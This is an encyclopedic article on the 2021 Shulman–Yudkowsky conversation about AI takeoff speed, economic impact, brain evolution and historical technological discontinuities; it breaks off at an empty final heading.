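# The 2021 conversation between Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI progress and takeoff

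## The conversation and the debate it joined

On 21 and 22 September 2021, the researchers Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a group chat about how artificial intelligence (AI) would develop on its way to human-level ability and what would follow. Yudkowsky expected the decisive change to come abruptly, with little sign beforehand in economic statistics. Shulman expected AI to produce a great deal of economic value first, and he read the record of technical progress as much smoother than Yudkowsky did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, published the log on its blog on 4 December 2021 as *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*.

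The log belongs to the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a series of chats that MIRI describes as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". It keeps the jokes, typos and time stamps. Its two sections are numbered 9.14 and 10.1 because the numbering runs through the whole series. In the first, Shulman posts a long message of numbered points at 20:30, and the exchange ends a little after 22:30, when he goes to bed. The second runs from 3:05 to 11:25 the next morning. The log has no introduction, and Shulman opens by saying that he will "interject" some points about an earlier discussion. Readers who have not seen that discussion will soon get lost.

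Shulman belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, according to MIRI's list of participants. The other speakers in the log are Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, does not speak, but his views come up throughout because he had been Yudkowsky's main opponent for the previous week.

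### Takeoff, loss and scaling laws

The dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive ability. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. People who expect a quick takeoff usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, the improved AI does that research faster, and the cycle repeats. The chat's slang for this is "foom". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, considers the possibility that such an explosion could bring a century of technological progress within a few years.

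Much of the evidence on AI progress comes as graphs of loss, a measure of a model's prediction error. A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its loss on a text is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The higher that probability, the lower the loss. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 on that word, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2.

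A scaling law is a fitted formula for calculating a model's loss from its size, its data or its training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). The usual form is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in one of these inputs cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Such a formula can be used to forecast the loss of a model that nobody has built yet, which is an example of trend extrapolation, or forecasting by extending a measured trend. Much of the participants' disagreement was about how often to expect discontinuities, which are jumps in a trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate.

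### The week before

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" defined slow takeoff in a way that can be checked against statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the 3 to 4% annual growth that Christiano quoted for recent years, the world economy takes around twenty years to double. Doubling in four requires about 19% a year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be an unprecedented boom, and it is slow only compared with a change from ordinary growth to an unrecognisable world with no boom in between.

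Yudkowsky expected that second world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the log of 14 and 15 September, he goes through the essay section by section at the request of Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI. His main forecast was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He argued that world output is the sum of so many small things, with so many bottlenecks along each chain of production, that a large improvement in one place barely changes the total. He therefore expected AI to matter little to the economy until it crossed a threshold and no longer needed the human economy. A week later, he said that having 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism does not get you even 10% of the impact.

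Christiano's case for gradual change considers the point at which AI's contribution to AI research matches the human contribution and begins to overtake it. If AI's contribution grows smoothly, progress at that point is still at the familiar human pace, with AI systems taking about a year to become twice as useful. Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds.

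Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops do not behave this way. He pointed to the neutron multiplication factor of a nuclear pile, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. Two piles with factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost identical, but after 10,000 rounds of fission, the reaction in the first has shrunk to about one part in 22,000, while the reaction in the second has grown about 22,000-fold. This shows that a small difference in design can make an enormous difference in outcome, but it shows less about speed. The reaction in the second pile grows by only a tenth of a percent per round, and it looks sudden because the rounds are so short. We cannot infer from the analogy how long a round of AI improvement would take.

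Cotra put this more clearly when the argument resumed on 20 and 21 September, in the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. She asked how long a given AI system would take to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. All three agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, never would. Some later system would be the first that could. Yudkowsky, as Cotra understood him, expected that system to need quite a short time, while Christiano expected it to need a long time and later systems to need less, perhaps half as much each year. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. Both men accepted that a system able to do it in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but they disagreed about whether it would clearly come more than two years earlier.

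This reflected different views of how technology develops. Yudkowsky suggested that the question was whether AGI resembles a single innovation or the performance of a whole industry. Christiano used the same distinction, arguing that innovations start out small and weak, and that by the time they matter a great deal they have become industries, with many firms spending heavily on steady improvement. He thought deep learning, the method behind systems like GPT-3, was already well on its way to becoming such an industry. He said that AI would develop like computers, cars or solar panels, and that Yudkowsky was predicting it would develop like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' aeroplane would illustrate his view as well as nuclear weapons did.

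Yudkowsky also objected to the economics of Christiano's forecast. It seemed to him to require that everyone already know which line of research leads to AGI, so that nobody could put $1 billion of computing into it before somebody else had put in $100 million. He accepted that some industries, such as chipmaking, work like that, but denied that this is normal when a big advance arrives. He thought anyone who expected AI research to become more like that should explain how they knew. Christiano had a partial answer, since he forecast trillions of dollars of investment and expected spending on that scale to eliminate neglected areas of research, but this made his original forecast depend on a second one.

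### The bet they could not find

Since both men thought the record favoured their own way of reasoning, Christiano proposed that they bet. He offered to bet on the economic value of language models after two, five and ten years, scores on benchmarks, robotics, wages, the price of computing, or any other quantity Yudkowsky named. Yudkowsky declined nearly all of these bets. He expected most trends to continue for the next few years, as he thought any superforecaster (someone with a proven record in forecasting contests) would, and his confident predictions were about the very end of the process, when no one could collect. One proposed bet was on whether world output would grow 10% in a year before AI destroyed the world. Yudkowsky could win it only once everyone was dead, whereas Christiano could win it while there was still time to collect.

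Yudkowsky offered what he called a weak prediction, that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it would keep shrinking. Christiano was ready to bet on numbers for that. Yudkowsky then worried that they would both extrapolate the same shrinkage. He said he really expected some trend to break upward but couldn't say which, so he would have to bet on a whole portfolio of trends. Cotra suggested a basket of benchmarks, which seems to address that problem, but Yudkowsky and Christiano still didn't agree on a bet.

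Christiano's complaint seems fair. If Yudkowsky's view gives the same forecasts as everyone else's for years ahead, then events in those years cannot count in its favour, yet he had been citing events such as the victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over a champion Go player as if they did. Someone who expects surprises but cannot name one may still be right, but will find it much harder to claim a track record.

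Instead of a bet they settled for describing what each world would look like, and two names came out of that. At 17:11 on 21 September Yudkowsky said that if the carmaker Tesla were gearing up to build a fully self-duplicating factory, including its mining inputs, chips and solar panels, "we're clearly in the Paulverse and not in the Eliezerverse". Other signs followed:

- Yudkowsky said that once spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, an observer should start to lean weakly towards the Paulverse. Spending of $10 trillion was something he thought the Paulverse predicted perhaps twenty times more strongly.
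- Christiano said that slow growth of AI overall would be significant evidence for the Eliezerverse. So would AI that looked very capable and added little value, or a big break in the trend relating a model's size to its performance.

The last topic of the afternoon was GPT-3. Christiano did not think it lacked any "core of generality". He expected that stacking more layers, perhaps with a change to the loss, would be enough for its successors to seem like a rather dim person and later a bright one. Yudkowsky expected that this would first require a big architectural innovation. They stopped a little after six, when Yudkowsky was running out of energy. Shulman started writing about two and a half hours later.

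### Shah's summary

At 3:05 the next morning, Shah gave the clearest account of what divided the two sides. He started with what they shared. Both extrapolate from trends, and both accept that choosing the trend takes judgement. One can project world output by assuming steady growth of 3% a year or a growth rate that keeps rising, and the two forecasts differ greatly. Both sides also accept that a trend can break for foreseeable reasons, when whatever drives it changes. For instance, nobody can keep doubling spending on AI every few months, so a careful forecaster looks at spending trends separately.

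Shah described the two sides as disagreeing about what drives an intelligent being's effect on the world. In his account, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares believe it is a single underlying thing, which might be called general cognition, that goes from absent to human level or above with nothing in between. On this view, rats, dogs and chimpanzees can be impressive without having any of it. Christiano believes that no such single thing exists, or that it appears well below human level. He sees only increasingly general rules of thumb, which have more impact as they accumulate. Shah added that this second view might be closer to his own than to Christiano's.

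If Shah was right, the search for a bet failed because the two views agree about almost everything until the single thing appears. This is mostly persuasive, but it oversimplifies Yudkowsky's position. A reader pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* that Yudkowsky also expected more jumps than Christiano did in ordinary technical progress, because he thought technology had usually advanced that way, and that one can check for those jumps early. Shah also thought general cognition appeared in the step from chimpanzees to humans. Cotra wrote later that morning that she now understood Yudkowsky to place the crucial improvement in brains much further back, after the dinosaurs.

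### Shulman's own position

Yudkowsky tended to treat Shulman and Christiano as one party, writing of "Carl/Paul-style reasoning", but he asked how far Shulman had formed his opinions independently of Christiano and Open Philanthropy. Cotra joked that few of Open Philanthropy's opinions were independent of Shulman, "the source of all opinions". Shulman replied that he had worked out the arguments about brain evolution himself long before, and that Christiano had heard them and had come up with some of them independently. He said the estimates of how much of the economy AI could reach were his alone. He had already held roughly his present view on discontinuities, and data from the research group AI Impacts had made him surer of it. Agreement between Shulman and Christiano therefore counts for more than a single opinion, though they had discussed the brain evidence with each other.

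Soon afterwards, Yudkowsky asked what event would convince Shulman that he was in the Eliezerverse, if world output had not turned sharply upward three years before it. Shulman replied, "You may be confusing my views and Paul's." He agreed with Christiano about how smooth technical progress had been, but he was not there to defend the definition of slow takeoff. He expected an intelligence explosion within a year of broadly human-level AGI, which is a good deal closer to Yudkowsky's view than the word "slow" suggests.

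### Readers and later use

The log drew little notice. The copy on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has no comments. The copy on LessWrong, an older forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, has about fifteen. Several of those are about side issues, such as whether the Covid vaccines arrived at record speed and whether the small firm DeepL translates better than Google.

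Later writers have occasionally linked to the conversation. The incoming links listed on the LessWrong copy include the next two logs in the series, an introductory text on AGI from December 2023, and two posts from 2026. One of the 2026 posts, *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion* (January), argues that an intelligence explosion may be close, a possibility that Shulman and Yudkowsky both took for granted.

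The other is by Richard Ngo, whose request had prompted Yudkowsky's commentary. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026), Ngo treats Shulman and Christiano as examples of people who forecast AGI with economic abstractions, and Yudkowsky as someone who thinks economics offers little insight into it. He mostly criticizes economic thinking but credits its users with some big successes over the past decade, including predicting that AI would spread through society and attract unprecedented investment. One explanation he considers is that economic reasoning works well while institutions are roughly stable, but thinkers like Yudkowsky have a better chance of predicting the largest shifts.

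## What animal brains and past technologies show about sudden progress

Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, so both sides looked to the evolution of brains for hints about AI. Yudkowsky argued that the same amount of extra brain uses a smaller share of a large animal's energy than of a small one's. So if a bigger brain reliably made an animal more intelligent, large dinosaurs should have become clever long before any ape did. Elephants should have become clever too, since their brains already weigh three or four times as much as ours and they do not face the human risk of death in childbirth from a baby's large head.

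Since neither happened, Yudkowsky concluded that hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, had better brain "software", so that each added neuron gave them more intelligence. He compared this software to the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and argued that evolution had to invent it before a large brain was worth having. A similar discovery may yet make extra computing power improve AI much more than it does now.

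He had no calculation to back this up. When Cotra asked for one, he described a graph that someone could draw but could not point to an existing one. Christiano objected that the argument proves too much. Birds get more intelligence out of each unit of energy than primates do, so a clever brain that uses less energy is biologically possible, yet primates never evolved one. Evolution often fails to produce traits that animals would have had enough energy to support. Christiano also thought that elephants might well have become intelligent within 100 million years or so, and dinosaurs within a few hundred million, if a faster lineage had not done so first.

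### What intelligence is worth to an elephant

Shulman had once shared Yudkowsky's worry, and he began by asking how much intelligence helps other animals. The reported correlation between IQ and success at work is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, about 0.4 for simple jobs and about 0.2 for repetitive manual labour. An animal that has no hands, or spends its days grazing, can presumably do even less with a good idea. Shulman reckoned that if the correlation for such animals is 0.1 or 0.05 (both guesses), they benefit from intelligence 4 to 10 times less than humans do.

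They are also not enough, as Shulman's second point shows. Elephants weigh about 40 times as much as humans, and orcas more than 60 times. Energy use rises more slowly than body mass, in proportion to mass to the power 3/4 or perhaps 2/3. An elephant therefore uses about 16 times as much energy as a human (40 to the power 3/4), or about 12 times as much (40 to the power 2/3), so a human-sized brain would use a correspondingly smaller share of its energy. Even if intelligence is also worth 4 to 10 times less to the elephant, its benefit relative to that share of energy is still between 1.2 (12 divided by 10) and 4 (16 divided by 4) times as high as for a human. For an orca, it is between 1.5 and 5.4 times as high.

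Dinosaurs may be easier to explain. If their body temperature followed their surroundings, as a lizard's does, they had about a tenth of the energy of a mammal of the same size. A dinosaur as heavy as an elephant would then have had only 1.2 to 1.6 times the energy of a human, and most of Yudkowsky's puzzle would disappear. But researchers still debate dinosaur metabolism, as Shulman noted.

### How brains pack their neurons

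Shulman next argued that primates and birds may owe their success to better hardware. He cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who has counted the neurons in many species. Among rodents, a brain with ten times the neurons is about 40 times as heavy; among primates, it is only about 13 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's 76, but the capuchin has more than three times as many neurons in its cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and thought. Signals also travel shorter distances in a compact brain, so it may think faster than a whale's brain with a similar number of neurons.

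Later counts support the contrast, though the gap for whole brains is a little smaller. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* gives an exponent of about 1.5 for rodents and rabbits, so ten times as many neurons means about 32 times the mass. The difference is larger for the cortex alone. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014) compared 41 species and found an exponent of 1.087 in primates and 1.688 in all the others, which makes the increase in mass about 12-fold in primates and 49-fold in the rest. In most mammals the average neuron gets bigger as the cortex gains neurons, and they propose that early primates nearly stopped this growth. It continued in hoofed grazers, and *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that their brains are much larger than those of primates with as many neurons.

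Tight packing cannot be the whole explanation, because the brains of insectivores such as shrews also grow almost in proportion to their number of neurons, with an exponent of 1.016, and shrews have stayed small. Yudkowsky had already told Christiano that if synapses (the connections between neurons) only had to be smaller and need fewer resources, they should have taken over the world ages earlier. This is a reasonable argument about evolution, but it supports his view of AI less well. Shulman described progress in computer hardware as quite continuous, so if the primate breakthrough was mainly in hardware, it gives little reason to expect a sudden discovery in software.

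Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, which makes them an apparent counterexample. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the neurons of one adult male and found 97.5% of the 257 billion in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. This elephant had 45 neurons there for each one in the cortex, compared with an average of about four in other mammals. The researchers suggest that the extra neurons serve the trunk or the animal's very low-pitched calls. Its cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in humans. By the non-primate exponent of 1.688, an elephant would need a cortex about six times as heavy, some 17 kilograms, to match the human number.

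Human neuron counts are less certain than these comparisons suggest. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the usual total of 86 billion could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Another review, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, gives 12 to 16 billion for humans and 6 to 11 billion for large-brained species such as whales and elephants. Humans probably have the most cortical neurons of these species, but their lead over some whales is under 10% if the review's lowest human figure and highest figure for the other species are used. If that is right, the number of neurons explains little of the difference between whales and humans.

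### Differences between people

Shulman's last piece of biological evidence was that people with larger brains score somewhat higher on cognitive tests. The correlation is about 0.3 to 0.4 after correction for measurement error, so brain volume is associated with 9 to 16% of the variation in ability. The genetic correlation in the study he cited is 0.24, or about 6% of the genetic variation. He suggested that much of the rest may come from harmful mutations, curiosity, the length of childhood and the motivation to think things through. He saw a parallel with machine learning, where a model's size, experience and rewards all matter.

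Christiano had used the same correlation to compare species. Extending the human trend down to a chimpanzee's brain size gives an IQ of about 40, about four standard deviations below the human average, and he thought this roughly matched the gap we observe. Yudkowsky objected that most people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains, so they do not show what a healthy smaller brain would be like. A correlation that explains so little of the variation among people is also a poor basis for extrapolating that far.

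Shulman leaned towards scale as the explanation but admitted that his answers to the evolutionary puzzle "still are not fully satisfying". He wanted detailed data on the genetic differences in ability that are unrelated to brain volume, and on how they evolved. Yudkowsky had similarly told Cotra that he would like to see a paper dating the mutations in brain-related genes.

On 22 September, Cotra also questioned the timing of the crucial innovation. She now took Yudkowsky to believe that it came long before humans in the case of brains, and she asked why its counterpart in AI should lie in the future. She suggested that it might have been the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the standard method of training them, which she dated to the 1980s. If Yudkowsky would count the Transformer as such an innovation, she was not sure that they disagreed, because past trends in software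 already include advances of that size.

The log contains no direct answer. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Shulman and Yudkowsky thought Cotra had misread Yudkowsky. In this reader's view, Yudkowsky also expected a later innovation within the human line that was good for chipping handaxes and turned out to be good for building spaceships. Yudkowsky had said the day before that he expected many changes in brain circuitry during that period. But he also said he was less sure of this than of the claim about dinosaurs, and his forecast of a future discovery depends on the less certain claim.

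### The search for jumps in technology

Shulman's evidence about technology in general came mainly from AI Impacts. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it expanded until 2020, the group looked for inventions that might have caused sudden progress, found historical data on a relevant measure, and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each advance was. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, an invention that raises it to 800 delivers 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the advance broke from it.

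They examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had one that was both large and robust. Ten events were responsible for all the large, robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern and the George Washington Bridge
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile
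- the Paris Gun, a German gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- a ceramic that superconducts at an unusually high temperature

The researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these results as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

These data had made Shulman surer of his view, but Grace (2020), the project's first-listed author, wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps now seemed more common than she had thought, though "still not that common". On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in a trend, a substantial share for events that people often call negligible.

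The kinds of trends that jumped are better evidence for Shulman, who expected smoother progress on measures that matter to large markets. Trends in product features that are not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The two AI trends in the dataset were smooth by comparison. Chess programs had no jump of ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when the neural network AlexNet appeared in 2012. But these are only two trends, and the one for image recognition had just two years of data before AlexNet.

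The transatlantic flight of 1919 supports Yudkowsky's view that steady improvement can have little visible effect until it passes a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole distance, at an average speed about four times that of the fastest liner. But the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which Yudkowsky had offered as an example, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships even if it had been able to cross in 1903, which supports Christiano's view that first versions are weak. Forecasters can predict such jumps only if they watch the right trend. Grace adds that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump in 1957, when missiles first had the range to cross an ocean.

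### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb increased the energy of explosives per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump. The bomb used newly discovered physics, and by the time scientists understood that it was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. The Manhattan Project, which built it, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A nuclear chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so no one could build a small version first.

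Shulman accepted that the bomb was an extreme case, but pointed out that the biggest military spender had built it and that the large gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. AI Impacts' data are consistent with this, though the evidence is weak. The first nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. Yudkowsky had already complained to Christiano about this sort of argument, saying that one can surely find a graph on which even nuclear weapons look like business as usual. He was right that the answer depends on the choice of measure. Cost is useful for predicting when an industry will adopt a technology, but would have been a poor guide to whether a single aircraft could destroy a city.

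### Go

Yudkowsky saw the victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo as a shock that forecasts of smooth progress had missed. Christiano replied that Go programs had been improving by about one stone (a fixed difference in playing strength) a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat the professional player Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier, which is close to the old trend, and one of those stones came from more computing power during play.

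AlphaZero, which followed, was a clear break in the trend. Christiano put it about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took roughly five. He allowed for better hardware and inflated ratings, and his best guess was that AlphaZero was "probably 10 years ahead". This is a significant concession. AI Impacts counts jumps of ten years or more as discontinuities, and Shulman had said that AI software does not make drastic jumps "like 10 year gains in 1", though AlphaZero's gain took longer than one year.

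Christiano and Shulman both attributed the sudden progress in Go to earlier neglect, since few people had worked seriously on it before DeepMind enormously increased the spending. Chess had received far more attention, and its progress was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. This fits their general view, but it only reassures us about AGI if the research leading to AGI is as crowded as computer chess was, which Yudkowsky doubted.

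Shulman had also bet that AlphaGo would beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly because of this analysis. This is one of the few forecasts in the argument that someone made in advance and bet on. Yudkowsky had told Christiano that the really impressive feat would be to have predicted anything like AlphaGo. But he had added that most of his surprise came from its earlier win over Fan Hui, and Shulman made his bet after that match and drew on its result.

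### What the record can say about AI

Another reader of the LessWrong copy sorted all this evidence into two kinds: evidence specific to AGI, such as the evolution of brains, and evidence about technology in general. In the reader's account, Yudkowsky puts most weight on the first kind, while Christiano and Shulman put most on the second. They expect smooth progress wherever many people are working on a problem that offers many ways to improve, because small discoveries add up. The history of bridges and explosives doesn't show whether intelligence is such a problem, and the evidence from brains is too ambiguous to settle it. It seems reasonable to start from the historical record and expect gradual progress, but without much confidence.

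Google DeepMind later based part of its safety planning on the same record. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power, data and research effort behind them. It cites the AI Impacts search as evidence that such jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard on progress. The assumption does not cover calendar time, because AI systems that do research could increase the effort so quickly that progress looks sudden. Yudkowsky could accept this kind of continuity and still expect takeoff to take only days. AI Impacts also measured its jumps in years, so its data do not directly test an assumption about inputs.

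The paper also allows that a new paradigm could make the historical comparison useless. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise describes sudden, broad improvements in algorithms as rare but impossible to rule out, based on very limited evidence. Google DeepMind's researchers think the most compelling argument for jumps is that some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once, which is close to what Yudkowsky expected. They consider this unlikely to matter much because other fields have thresholds too, and jumps are still rare there. But thresholds played a part in at least three of the ten largest breaks AI Impacts found (the transatlantic flight, the intercontinental missile and the atomic bomb), so they deserve more weight than the paper gives them.

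## How much AI changes the economy before human-level AI

Shulman and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much the economy would use AI as it improved. Yudkowsky thought that regulators and slow institutions would keep most useful AI out of the economy until it no longer needed anyone's permission. Shulman rejected the idea that "regulation strangles all big GDP boosts". (GDP, gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year.) He went through the US government's breakdown of GDP by industry, looking for large sectors where the law already allows automation.

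| Sector | Yearly size, as Shulman gave it | Why he thought AI could spread there |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | Robotic factories are legal, and firms can build them in friendly places |
| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | There are few rules, and Amazon mainly lacked better robot software |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Regulators had allowed Tesla's Autopilot and welcomed cars as safe as human drivers |
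| Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels | About $1 trillion | Machines may take orders and track stock |
| Software | Nearly half a trillion | Almost nobody regulates how firms write it |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | There is room for AI in sales and management |
| Construction | Hundreds of billions | Builders could do the work the law allows more efficiently |

Even in medicine and law, he said, a licensed professional could relay a machine's advice and serve many more clients. Cost and the machines' limited ability held back automation in most of these sectors. Tesla had given up plans for a more fully robotic factory because robots could not do some of the tasks cheaply enough, and Waymo's driverless cars did not yet seem as safe as human drivers.

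Shulman then considered "legions of super charismatic AI chatbots". They could sell things, do much of the work in the sectors above, and coach manual workers through jobs that normally take more skill. He thought this would be enough to more than double GDP, even with a strong Baumol effect.

### The Baumol effect

The effect is named after the economist William Baumol. When only some kinds of work become far more productive, the rest take up a growing share of workers and spending and limit the growth of the whole economy.

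Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and each unit of output takes one day of desk work and one day of manual work. Fifty people do each kind, so the economy makes 50 units a day. If AI does all the desk work at no cost, everyone can move to manual work, and output doubles to 100 units a day. Further improvements in desk AI won't raise it any more. If AI only makes desk work ten times faster, about nine people must still do desk work, and output reaches about 91 units a day. In general, if AI does a share s of all work at no cost, and each unit of output still needs the same mix of work, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level.

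By this formula, the sectors Shulman listed would not be enough to double output. The sizes he gave add up to about $6 trillion, and US GDP was about $22 trillion in early 2021. If AI did all the work in those sectors at no cost, output would rise by less than 40%. The rest would have to come from other sectors, from people spending more on whatever had become cheap, or from making the remaining human work more productive. Coaching manual workers matters because it speeds up work that would otherwise be the bottleneck. Shulman gave no calculation, though, so his figure is a judgement about what such chatbots could do.

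He also qualified this claim by saying that AI that capable would be so valuable for AI research that much of it would go there and feed the intelligence explosion. Before that point, he said, whatever weaknesses kept AI from fully automating research would also cause problems in other sectors.

### An economy that turns AI away

Yudkowsky had given his reasons earlier the same day, in the log by Christiano and colleagues. He said that a car able to handle 99% of road situations is "economically almost worthless". People could build new fenced and gated cities where such cars were the only traffic, he said, but nobody was doing so. He could imagine a world similar to ours, but with open borders and no laws restricting the supply of housing and medicine, where output might double before AGI had much effect. On Earth, he expected the economy to accept little from AI as capable as a chimpanzee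 and little more from AI as capable as a "village idiot", and he expected that even half-genius systems would not get permission to build houses.

Christiano replied that housing and healthcare were the wrong places to look, since nobody expected rapid growth to begin there. He was more interested in the industries that make computing hardware, data centres, and the factories and solar panels behind them. Cotra pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to share work among its AI chips and that programmers had started to use Codex, OpenAI's coding model, neither of which needed a regulator's approval.

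Yudkowsky conceded that a much better Codex could be useful in many parts of the economy, whereas a company can gain only so much by scheduling its chips better. He doubted that ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, but said he could easily be wrong about that. He also said some growth would fit his own view. If world output rose by only 10%, because computing power production had quadrupled from 2.5% of that output, it would start to look to him like part of an intelligence explosion. A boom confined to computing would therefore be weaker evidence against his view than a general boom.

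### Vaccines and the missing disasters

Yudkowsky responded to Shulman's list by trying the same style of reasoning on early 2020, rather than disputing individual sectors, and reported that "it returns a lot of errors". In his parody, the world has many regulators, so some of them will surely let firms build factories for mRNA vaccines long before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the vaccines. Individuals and a few countries such as Israel will pay high prices for early doses. Their experience will prove that the vaccines work, other rich countries will follow, and President Trump will overrule the FDA if it gets in the way. Each step sounds sensible, but the world did not handle the pandemic this way.

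Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are among the most regulated tenth of sectors, and that regulators had moved much faster than usual, though still abysmally slowly compared with what would have been reasonable. He had lost an even-odds bet on whether the United States would control the pandemic under Trump, but had won a bet that vaccines would be approved and delivered faster than ever before.

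One reader of the LessWrong copy denied that Covid vaccines were developed unusually fast. In the 1957 influenza pandemic, American officials sent the virus to manufacturers on 12 May, trials began in July, and Britain had a vaccine in October. That took about five months, compared with about eleven for Covid. A second reader replied that Shulman was right if influenza is excluded, because manufacturers already update that vaccine every year. On a list of other important vaccines, the average development time was 29 years, and the fastest, for rabies, took four. Excluding influenza seems fair, since no one had an approved human coronavirus vaccine to adapt. Shulman's bet is decent evidence that urgent demand can speed up even a heavily regulated sector.

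Another reader pointed out that the parody tests a different claim from Shulman's. The parody depends on strict regulators behaving wisely, whereas Shulman needed only many uses that no strict regulator controls. This is a good reply to the parody, but it doesn't address another commenter's tentative suggestion that regulation may arrive only once computers are close to transforming a sector. Shulman's list could not rule that out, because it described the rules for industries that AI was not yet threatening.

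Yudkowsky also complained more broadly that the list read like a recipe full of cheerful ingredients that "doesn't say how many teaspoons of disaster to add". He asked for a concrete scenario with about as many disasters as history books contain. Shulman replied that the statistics on past growth and AI progress already include "a normal rate of insanity and screwups". For instance, firms had failed to rush to build larger neural networks during the previous decade, although they could have afforded to. He expected AI to have a very large effect even after "a historically typical haircut". Cotra asked Yudkowsky the next morning what he thought of this argument, but the log contains no direct answer.

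The argument is strong for someone extending a trend, because past mistakes already slowed that trend. The list of sectors, however, describes what AI could do where the law permits it, not a trend, and firms may adopt only part of that for other reasons. Shulman needed to say how large a discount he was applying, but didn't.

### Less than a year from AGI to explosion

Yudkowsky suspected that Shulman expected AGI to take longer. Yudkowsky himself did not expect AI to be "incredibly powerful tech" for more than six months before the end, with time to enter the economy. Shulman said this was not the reason, since he too expected an explosion, or the end of the world, within a year of broadly human-level AGI.

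Shulman and Yudkowsky disagreed about the years before human-level AI. Shulman expected "tons of economic value" from AI that was still worse than people at general reasoning but had other advantages, such as far more experience than any person could gain in a lifetime. He also expected its effect on the economy to accelerate, because later systems could manage their own deployment and would depend less on people for the remaining tasks. In the example above, the manual half of the work would shrink as well.

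Yudkowsky said that his view "permits but does not mandate" some strangely powerful uses of AI a couple of years before the end. It equally permits AI to reach the level of a chimpanzee, which has little economic value, and then to improve very quickly once it can think in a fully general way. He saw a great economic boom as only one of many stories he could imagine, and thought Shulman and Christiano were both too attached to it.

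This makes the forecasts hard to test. In comments on Christiano's essay a week earlier, Yudkowsky had objected to the slogan "Slower takeoff means faster progress". People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later in calendar time, and earlier only relative to superintelligence. The same is true of Shulman's forecast, so a year without a boom counts against it only if AGI turns out to have been close.

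### Chips and investment since 2021

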